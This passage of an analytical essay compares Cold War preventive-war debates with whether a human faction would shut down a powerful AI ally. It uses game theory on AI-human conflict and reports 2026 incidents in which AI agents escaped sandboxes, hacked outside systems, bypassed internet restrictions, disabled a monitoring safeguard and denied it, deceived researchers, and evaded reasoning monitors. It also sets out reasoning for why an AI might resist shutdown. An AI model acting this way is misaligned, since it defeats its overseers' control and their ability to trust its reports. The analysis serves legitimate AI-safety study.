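| NSC-68, April 1950 | Nitze's team, in advice to Truman | Bombing would not make Moscow surrender; Americans and their allies would find it repugnant | Whether the moral objection would stand if victory looked likely |
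| Broadcast, September 1950 | Truman | Preventive war is a weapon of dictators | Whether he would say the same if he could win cheaply |

The British rejected the plan because the military odds were poor. The moral question barely came up, apart from Ismay's objection to using German troops. The planners' instructions were to assume full public support, so their report cannot show whether that support existed. Without it, the war would have been politically impossible, whatever the Allies' military strength. The chiefs did not need to find out, because the odds were poor even with full public support.

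This case counts against the theory that democracies cannot plan such wars. Churchill led a democracy and had an election coming, but he still ordered the study. Secrecy helped, because voters could not object to a plan they did not know about. The British never got far enough to show how a democratic government would have moved from a secret study to an open attack.

In 1947 the Joint Chiefs passed the Crossroads paragraphs up to Truman rather than refusing them, and Gentile quotes no reply from him. The episode is some evidence against a strong moral taboo, since the chiefs sent the proposal to the president without disowning it, although nobody had asked them to prepare a strike.

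NSC-68 treats it as obvious, near the start, that preventive war was "generally unacceptable to Americans", but then goes through the military case anyway. Silverstone presents the paper as a rejection on moral grounds, and his long quotation from it omits the estimate that bombing would not make the Kremlin surrender. With that estimate included, NSC-68 gives two independent reasons against preventive war, and either would have been enough for its readers.

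The moral passage is also mostly a forecast of how the public and the allies would react to a surprise attack. Nitze's team may have found such an attack repugnant themselves, but a planner with no scruples could have written the same passage, because an angry public and hostile allies make a war harder to win. Marshall, the new defense secretary that autumn, similarly argued that the moral advantage of holding back would outweigh any military advantage from attacking. He was treating a good reputation as an asset and weighing it against others. The two explanations therefore overlap more than the scholars' labels suggest, because even a planner who cares only about winning has to take other people's moral objections into account.

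Truman's broadcast comes closest to a refusal on principle. He gave it a week after Matthews's speech, ordered no new study, and did not mention the chances of success. But NSC-68 had reached him in April, so he already had the military estimate. He also needed to keep the support of fifty-odd governments for the war in Korea, and he could hardly have said that he would attack if he had more bombs. A moral reason was the natural one to give in public, whatever else he thought. He was probably sincere, since he consistently gave the same reason afterwards.

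In Britain in 1945 and under Eisenhower in 1954, the odds of winning and the damage a war would do were enough to stop leaders who had no recorded moral objection. No case from these years involves officials who expected to win with little damage but refused because attacking would be wrong. The cases therefore leave open whether principle alone would have stopped an attack.

The nearest thing to such a case came in October 1962, when some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba without warning. Robert Kennedy called this "Pearl Harbor in reverse", and History News Network credits him with turning the group from an air strike to a blockade. If that is right, a moral argument changed a decision that military men thought they could carry out. But an air strike risked nuclear war, so the advisers also had a practical reason to reject it.

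### Hindsight and the gaps in the record

Everyone who writes about these decisions knows that the Soviet Union collapsed without a world war. VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), an extract from *Ethical Realism*, treats the collapse as having "demolished" the preventive-war school, since the Soviet state was always weaker than it seemed and collapsed on its own. That is a fair verdict on the policy, but it is little help in judging what a careful person should have thought in 1949. The outcome also makes Truman's restraint look wise, though some of it may have been inattention.

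Advocates of an attack were also influenced by hindsight, as many people in the late 1940s believed that Britain and France could have prevented the Second World War by attacking Hitler in time. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone calls this an "iconic claim" and says he wrote a book because he was worried about how casually people reasoned from it. The comparison with Hitler made waiting look more dangerous after 1945 than it might have otherwise, just as the peaceful end of the Cold War makes attacking look more foolish now.

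Truman's memoirs are a smaller problem than Gentile suggests, because the 1950 broadcast supports what Truman wrote about his own view of preventive war. Gentile thinks Truman later read the deterrence of the 1950s back into the 1940s, which is a plausible criticism of how Truman described the planners.

Truman's silence before 1950 is harder to interpret. Silverstone finds no public comment by him on preventive war during the American atomic monopoly, and no direct answer to its advocates. He may have thought the idea too repugnant or too impractical to discuss, or he may hardly have thought about it, and his silence is consistent with all three.

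The record of the advocates has the opposite defect and may understate how many people wanted war. Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about preventive war because it violated the American ideal of never striking first. NSC-68 and the Crossroads report both stayed secret until 1975, and Johnson kept his views to private conversations. If officers and officials hid their support because they knew it was shameful, the surviving papers understate that support because the moral norm was strong. Counting advocates in the archives therefore cannot measure how strong the norm was, since a weaker norm would have left more of them on paper.

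## Whether a human faction would strike a powerful AI ally in time

American officials of the late 1940s had to decide how to deal with the Soviet Union, a country they had never controlled and could not inspect. A faction with an AI ally would start from a stronger position. Suppose a company, a government or a coalition has beaten its rivals by relying on a capable AI system for much of its research, planning and defence. The faction's leaders do not know what the system would do if nobody could stop it, but they can still shut it down or cut it off from the computers and tools it needs.

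A strike here means using that power before the system can prevent it. The faction could delete the system, switch it off, or restrict it so tightly that it could not pursue its own aims. The strike could be preventive or pre-emptive. A pre-emptive strike requires signs that the system is about to seize control, but a system that can plan ahead has good reason to hide them, so a faction that waits for such signs may never see any.

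The choice of whether to strike matters only for systems in a middle range of strength. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) defines that range. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals. The paper's example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems, roughly human-level with wide margins either way, have some chance of escaping human control but would take a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to predominate in the short and medium term. If capabilities grow quickly, though, an AI ally could pass through this range while its owners are still deciding what to do.

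### Why fast growth favours an early strike

In an earlier paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) made the case for expecting conflict by applying Fearon's theory of war to AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with human ones. Such a conflict could still end in a peaceful bargain, as most do.

The bargain may fail because the AI side keeps getting stronger. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this. More data and computing power have improved AI models by fairly predictable amounts. Larger models have sometimes suddenly managed tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. And AI systems may increasingly do the work of improving AI. He thinks the sudden jumps are among the most dangerous changes, because when power shifts gradually the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain. He also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who wrote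 that a rapid shift in power between states leaves the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. The rising side can work this out too, and may attack first.

A faction would have some control over this power shift, because it would pay for the computers and the training. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. In the two-period model, a reliable cap would keep the faction's chance of winning tomorrow equal to its chance today, which would remove the motive for a preventive strike. A faction that had already beaten its rivals could accept a cap more easily than one still in a race, but it would need a way to tell that the system had stopped improving.

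Goldstein argues that nobody can measure AI capabilities well enough for that kind of confidence. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so there is no record to go by, and the fighting might be over information and computer networks instead of land. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. The two sides could easily reach different estimates, since they may analyse the same information differently and each has reason to bluff. Suppose the humans put their chance of winning at 80 per cent and the system puts its own at 70 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, the humans expect fighting to get them 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original total, and the system expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Those shares add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to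 divide, so no bargain can satisfy both.

He expects humans in particular to be overconfident. Some will assume that an AI system can never be more than a docile tool, and will put their chance of winning at 100 per cent. They would see no reason to bargain, but also no reason to hurry, because a faction that is certain it can switch the system off next year loses nothing by keeping it this year. Truman seems to have felt much the same about the arms race before 1949, when he believed that the United States could stay ahead for years. Overconfidence about winning now makes a strike more likely, but a faction that is also overconfident about winning later is more likely to delay.

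Some things the two sides might bargain over would change the balance of power. Goldstein's main example is the off-switch, since accepting one would weaken the AI system and giving it up would weaken the humans. Fearon had described the same difficulty with strategically valuable territory such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has the advantage in the next dispute. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI system's freedom to improve itself either, because even limited improvement would shift power.

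The faction might fight a kind of limited war, trying to restrict the system without destroying it. Goldstein doubts that such a war would stay limited. Human enemies have held back by respecting lines that both could recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, but an AI system may have no territory or civilians of its own. In his illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. A system that saw a new restriction as the first step towards deletion might not expect the faction to show restraint.

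Promises between the faction and its AI ally would not help much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why other countries might not believe an American promise to use powerful AI with restraint. A penalty for breaking the promise that is large enough to deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far stronger. American aims might also change, because new people took office or because the prospect of dominance changed the people already there. Both problems apply to an AI ally's promises, and the second may be worse for an AI than for a country, since the faction could retrain the system or replace it with a version that has different aims. The faction's promise never to switch the system off would be no easier to believe.

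### The attack-or-ignore game

Salib and Goldstein model the argument as a game in which humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. They conclude that present law probably makes this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ranks the four outcomes as follows, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The humans' rank comes first in each pair.

| | The system ignores the humans | The system attacks |
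|---|---|---|
| **The humans ignore the system** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The humans attack** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the system is peaceful, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 2 by attacking and 1 by leaving it alone. The humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the system does, and the same is true for the system. Both attack and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

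Salib and Goldstein argue that a company would want to shut down even a system that was leaving it in peace, because the company owns everything the system produces and loses whatever effort the system spends on its own aims. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, and software companies retire faulty versions all the time. A system that foresaw this would have reason to resist. The police and the government would then take the owner's side, which gives the system reason to disable them too. Salib and Goldstein add that a company might be too quick to strike, because it would get the whole benefit of a shutdown while everyone shared the risk of retaliation.

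On this reasoning, a faction would hardly hesitate to strike its AI ally. It would also avoid some of the obstacles that Eisenhower saw to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, such as the need for a vote in Congress, because the owner of a computer program can delete it without one.

However, the humans would prefer to attack a peaceful system only if they had something to replace it with. A faction with no good substitute would rather keep the system, so its payoffs of 3 and 4 would swap. If the system came to need the humans in the same way, peace would be stable as long as each side expected it. But the humans could come to need the system while it stopped needing them. The system would then still do best by attacking, and a faction that wrongly thought the need was mutual would leave it alone and get the worst outcome in the table.

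### Contract rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein want to change these payoffs through law. They argue that threatening an AI system with punishment would add little deterrence, because a misaligned system already expects to be shut down. They also reject a simple right not to be shut down, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would help one side only at the other's expense.

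They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it, but small contracts would be enforceable. Humans might, for example, give a system some computing power to use as it liked in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of billions more would eventually be worth more to each side than a victory that ended trade.

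This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might for a long time, because even a system that was better at everything could gain by concentrating on what it did best and leaving some work to people. But they accept that a high-power system might need nothing from humans.

Paying an AI system in computing power is also a problem, because computing power is one of the main sources of its strength. Goldstein's argument about the off-switch applies here too, since the bargain that keeps the peace would shift the balance of power. Trade might discourage the faction from striking during the years when it could, and then stop restraining the system once the system no longer needed to trade. Supporters of the proposal could reply that a rich trading partner has a lot to lose from war, however strong it is, but that is true only while the system gains more from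 trade than it could get by force.

### Why the faction might leave the system running

The most practical reason not to strike is that the faction might depend on the system. By the time it had won, it might have spent years using the system to run its laboratories, supply lines and defences, and the people who once did that work might have left or lost the skill. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers how countries can discourage attacks on their AI programmes. He points out that rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. He is writing about states, but a useful AI ally would have this protection too, because each day it worked well would give its owners another reason not to switch it off.

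The faction might also fear that its defeated rivals, if they still had AI systems of their own, could recover during a long shutdown. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. A victorious faction would feel this pressure less than one that was still racing, but it would have more to lose.

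The faction would probably have no proof that the AI was hostile either. Both a trustworthy system and a patient hostile one would have served it well during the conflict, since the hostile one would also have needed the rivals out of the way. Years of loyal service would therefore be weak evidence of what the system would do once it no longer needed its owners, though people would still find that service reassuring. Rendall and his co-authors think decades without a nuclear war have led to complacency, and they worry that apparent success in aligning AI could have the same effect on governments and companies.

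Finally, the people in charge might not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They suggest that this disbelief could lower the risk of a preventive war between the United States and China. Their argument is about states, but disbelief could also keep a faction from striking its own AI system. Experience can change minds, though, and some AI developers paused work in 2026 after their systems broke limits.

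Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter more for deterrence than the actual pace. His chapter is also about attacks by one state on another, and he sets aside the possibility of AI starting a war on its own as unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Still, his argument suggests that a faction could strike a harmless system out of fear, or leave a dangerous one running because it saw no threat. Goldstein's theory assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, so it is a better guide to what a faction would have reason to do than to what it would actually do. Rendall and his co-authors briefly discuss conflict between humans and AI. They think the only chance to stop a hostile system would come before it reached superintelligence, and that each side might then have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

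*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI development, shows how several of these reasons could combine. The company OpenBrain depends on an AI system, Agent-4, for much of its daily work, including its computer security. Several odd test results suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company, though each could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model to help design a more transparent replacement. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes more training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

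The vote is fictional, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would behave. The scenario also has another ending, in which the company discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's later piece *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores the possibility that such a system would have fought back. OpenBrain also had not yet beaten its competitor, and a faction that had won could no longer say that it was two months from losing.

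### How far 1945 is a guide

In several ways, a strike on an AI ally would be easier than an attack on the Soviet Union. The British planners expected to be heavily outnumbered, while a faction that hosted its AI ally would own the buildings and control the power supply. American planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were, but the faction would probably know where its own computers were. It could also keep a copy of the AI and restart it if its suspicions proved wrong. Dulles's moral objection would also be weaker, because switching off an AI early on might not kill anyone.

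The British chiefs and Eisenhower rejected war mainly because the losses would have been too great or failure too likely. If those were also the main reasons in Washington before 1950, people in a similar position would be more willing to act against a system they could switch off with little loss. The restraint of the 1940s would then be poor evidence that a faction would hold back.

But the faction might not always be able to strike with so little loss. The Red Army could have answered an American attack by taking Western Europe, and an AI ally could come to hold similar hostages without threatening anybody. If the faction had handed over the running of its hospitals, power stations and air defences to the AI, shutting it down could kill people even if it did not resist. Goldstein also notes that data centres may be in cities, where attacking them by force would endanger people living nearby.

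The timing would also be worse for a faction than it was for the Americans. For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States could become stronger by waiting, but a faction's chance of safely switching off its AI ally would probably be highest at the start and fall from then on. At the start, the faction would also have the least evidence of hostility and feel the most gratitude. It might feel as grateful to a system that had just won its war as Truman said he had felt to the Russians at Potsdam.

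The Americans could also choose containment because they could rearm without Soviet help. A faction trying to contain its AI ally would need to grow stronger without it, or trust it to help build the means of containing it. Kennan had reasons to think the Soviet regime would weaken with time. Nobody has an equally good reason to expect an AI system to weaken, although retraining might improve its aims.

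The comparison suggests that an early strike on a powerful AI ally would be much more feasible than any attack on the Soviet Union that the Americans or the British considered, and that a late strike might be just as unattractive as those attacks were. It does not show whether a faction would recognise the early period before it ended.

### An invented example with no good moment to act

Suppose a faction values keeping a trustworthy system at 100 and losing control to a hostile one at 0. It can strike at any of four stages. A successful strike gives it 100 minus whatever the faction loses by doing without the system. A strike on a trustworthy system always succeeds because the system never resists, but a strike on a hostile system may fail and leave the faction with 0. With each stage, the faction's control over the system weakens, its dependence on the system increases, and the signs of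 hostility grow.

| Stage | Chance that a strike on a hostile system works | Cost of doing without the system | Faction's belief that it is hostile | Value of striking | Value of leaving it running | Belief needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 5% | 80 | 95 | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 40 | 25% | 57 | 75 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% | 60 | 50% | 28 | 50 | 79% |
| 4 | 5% | 80 | 80% | 4.8 | 20 | 99% |

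At stage 2, for example, a successful strike is worth 100 − 40 = 60. The strike fails only if the system is hostile and also manages to resist, which has a 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 per cent chance. Striking is therefore worth 60 × 0.95 = 57. Leaving the system running is worth 100 if it is trustworthy, which the faction thinks is 75 per cent likely, so it is worth 100 × 0.75 = 75. Striking would be better only if the faction thought the chance of hostility was above 45 per cent.

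At every stage the faction does better by leaving the system alone. Its suspicion rises from 5 to 80 per cent, but the suspicion it would need rises from 20 to 99 per cent and stays ahead the whole way. If the system is hostile, the faction loses everything without making a single choice that was wrong on the evidence it had. (The table follows one unlucky path. At stage 1 the faction thinks the system is 95 per cent likely to be trustworthy, so it should expect later evidence to be reassuring.)

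The leaders of such a faction might say they were waiting for more evidence. If evidence came no faster than in the table, waiting would amount to deciding never to strike. Conclusive proof would help, but only if it came early. At stage 2 it would make striking worth 48 and leaving the system running worth nothing, but at stage 4 it would make striking worth only 1.

A reliable off-switch would not be enough by itself. Even if every strike were certain to work, with dependence rising as in the table, leaving the system alone would still be better at stages 2 and 3, and the two options would tie at stage 4. Limiting dependence would help more. If the loss from doing without the system stayed at 20, striking would be slightly better at stage 2, by 76 to 75, and clearly better at stage 3, by 56 to 50. Mueller recommends keeping spare capacity and avoiding any single point of failure to protect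 against another country's attack. The same precautions would reduce what a faction would lose by switching off its own system.

The result also depends on how bad losing control would be. If the faction values that outcome at −400 instead of 0, because it thinks a hostile system might kill everyone, striking is better from the start, by 80 to 75, and stays better at every later stage. Much of the disagreement about whether to strike could come from different estimates of this number. A faction that counted only its own loss of power might use 0 when people outside it would use −400. Salib and Goldstein worry that a company would strike too readily because others share the risk of retaliation. But others also share the risk of leaving a hostile system running, so a company could just as easily wait too long.

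### If the system was trustworthy

A faction that struck when these figures justified it would often be striking a harmless system. At stage 1, a strike is worthwhile if the chance of hostility is above 20 per cent. If many factions struck at exactly that level of suspicion, and their estimates were accurate, four out of five would shut down a harmless system and lose whatever it could have done for them, such as the cancer cure in Salib and Goldstein's example.

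Such a strike would be a mistake in hindsight, but it could still be justified, since the faction could only act on what it knew. The evidence it should need depends on what the strike would do. A pause, with a copy of the system kept safe, does limited damage and can be reversed, so a modest suspicion may be enough. Permanently deleting the system should require more evidence, especially if AI systems turned out to have interests. Shutting down a system that hospitals relied on should require more still, because people could die because of a false suspicion.

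The faction would also need to avoid the reasoning of General Anderson, who treated the enemy's growing strength as an act of war. Applied to AI, that reasoning would justify striking any sufficiently capable system, however it had behaved. A system whose aims differed only slightly from its owners' would then have good reason to resist early, which is how Salib and Goldstein expect the conflict to begin.

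A trustworthy system would presumably accept a pause and help its owners prepare to manage without it. Acceptance would be little evidence of trustworthiness, because a hostile system still too weak to resist might accept too. But the preparations would be useful either way if the faction could check them for itself. Shutting the system down later would then do less harm, whether it was hostile or trustworthy.

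## What AI developers did in 2026 when their own systems broke limits

No human group has yet won a conflict with the help of an AI ally, so nobody has seen whether such a group would then strike its ally. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that compete to build the most capable AI models. In 2026 both found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies owned and still controlled these systems, and had some reason to distrust them. Each company paused part of its work.

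| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest training run |
| July and August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training | Several weeks, and longer for some of the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most |
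| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, though a successor came out on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training |

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could restart.

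OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its second reason for caution was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the July attack.

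Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. For other work, OpenAI required stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and automatic monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

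OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August with the new requirements in place but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had disclosed the attack on 21 July (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), so the large run was probably on hold for less than six weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The release did not depend on the delayed run, which was for later versions of the model.

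OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was better behaved than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation OpenAI had built based on the July attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI already knew that tests before release could miss problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company paused internal access to another model after limited use revealed failures that its tests had not caught.

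### Anthropic's narrower pause

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs of its own models. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it blamed a badly configured environment run by an outside firm. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own tests.

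Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* covered the same announcement but said that Anthropic had given no date for resuming them.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It built an automatic detector for bad behaviour, designed so that training would not teach the model to evade it. By the end of August most of the training had resumed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some of the remaining tasks were waiting for manual review by staff and others for an improved detector. The next day Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

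The public learned about the training pause only after most of it was over. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. But in mid-August Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that the two companies were diverging, with OpenAI the more cautious. A company deciding whether to slow down could therefore have badly misjudged what its main competitor was doing.

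According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the July incidents suggested that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests and were not pursuing goals of their own. The two companies therefore mostly treated the incidents as faults in training and security that they could repair, and neither described its models as enemies.

That may have been the right diagnosis, but it relied on methods that had just failed. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A faction trying to judge an AI ally would also have to rely on checks that can miss severe misalignment.

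### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to ask an outside chatbot questions. The training run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the company considered this a critical alert, it missed the 30-minute standard it had announced a month earlier.

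OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the scoring system had correctly penalised its behaviour. This was the closest either company came to permanently giving up a system, but the model was unfinished and had no customers.

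The pause ended on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. But in its first account, OpenAI said it had stopped one run and decided on the wider pause afterwards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that decision to hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. If he is right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

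Before it resumed training, OpenAI set teams of its own AI agents to break out of its research systems. It had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

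The company also said it would keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training and let them practise on a stored copy of the web. It would restore access once better safeguards could "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. The agent that caused the pause was already supposed to be offline, so the restart depended mainly on enforcing that restriction better.

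OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

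The search for flaws also depended on the kind of system OpenAI was trying to contain. In August the company had said it expected AI models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", which would make them harder to do without. If its agents had found a flaw and not reported it, OpenAI would have needed another way to find out.

Two more failures followed within a week of the restart. One model did not pass on an internal security alert, reasoning that it had been told not to send messages. On 6 October GPT-6 Astra, which had done well in the August simulation, removed a monitoring safeguard during a coding task and then denied it. OpenAI classed the matter as highly critical. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*, the company changed its software to block such attempts and began to study whether the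 two models tended to avoid oversight more widely. OpenAI did not mention another halt to training in its later public statements.

### The shelved model and its successor

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October and expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, during internal tests the model had not always followed instructions, had gone beyond its assigned tasks and had tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

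This was more deliberate than the summer pauses. OpenAI had found the problem in its own tests and gave up a nearly finished product while a rival was selling models to the same customers. But GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

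OpenAI's published safety results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, do not clearly show that the company had solved the problem. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that matching the old scores means losing ground, because he expects models to get better at recognising tests. The results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the version that OpenAI shelved, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on that version.

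In November OpenAI presented the cancellation as part of its normal policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company will pause training or hold back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

### What the companies left running

In response to these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted training, testing and new releases, but they did not withdraw the models that customers were already using. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of its September pause. A faction that struck its AI ally would lose time, as a developer does when it pauses training, and would also lose the system's daily work.

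The closest case to disabling a deployed system came in June, when Anthropic suspended access to its latest models. Earlier that month it had opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations, and the suspension annoyed customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that the US government had the models withdrawn and was involved when access returned in July. A blog is weak evidence for the government's role. If the post is right, the case shows that a developer can switch off a system in use and restore it within weeks, but the decision came from outside the company, and the worry was probably about what people might do with the models.

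The companies were also still competing with each other and with Chinese developers, so they had more reason to keep going than a faction that had already won. But their systems were commercial products, and they could lose some sales without risking anyone's survival, whereas a faction might need its AI ally for its defence.

The timing of the evidence may matter more than either difference. Most of the pauses began after a system had done something the company could see, and a patient hostile system would avoid doing anything visible.

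### The pressure to keep going

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic expressed concern about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. That summer it paused some of its training anyway, but this pause was much narrower than the one it had originally promised.

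Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest such sale in history. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027 and was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A delay of a few weeks could be expensive for either company, though neither published what its pauses had cost.

OpenAI's staff also felt pressure to advance the technology. When its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, announced the August restrictions, he spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to do so and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

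President Trump opposed a general slowdown. In late September he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. But Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and he intended to stay ahead. So a company that paused could not expect Washington to make its competitors pause too.

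### Attempts at joint restraint

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Some of the pressure to slow down came from researchers, including Anthropic's own employees, who warned that AI able to improve itself could soon escape human control, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

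Companies have selfish reasons to ask for common rules, which may burden a smaller rival more than themselves, but these two also slowed their own work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped general release of new frontier models and postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he admitted the setbacks had caused "costly delays".

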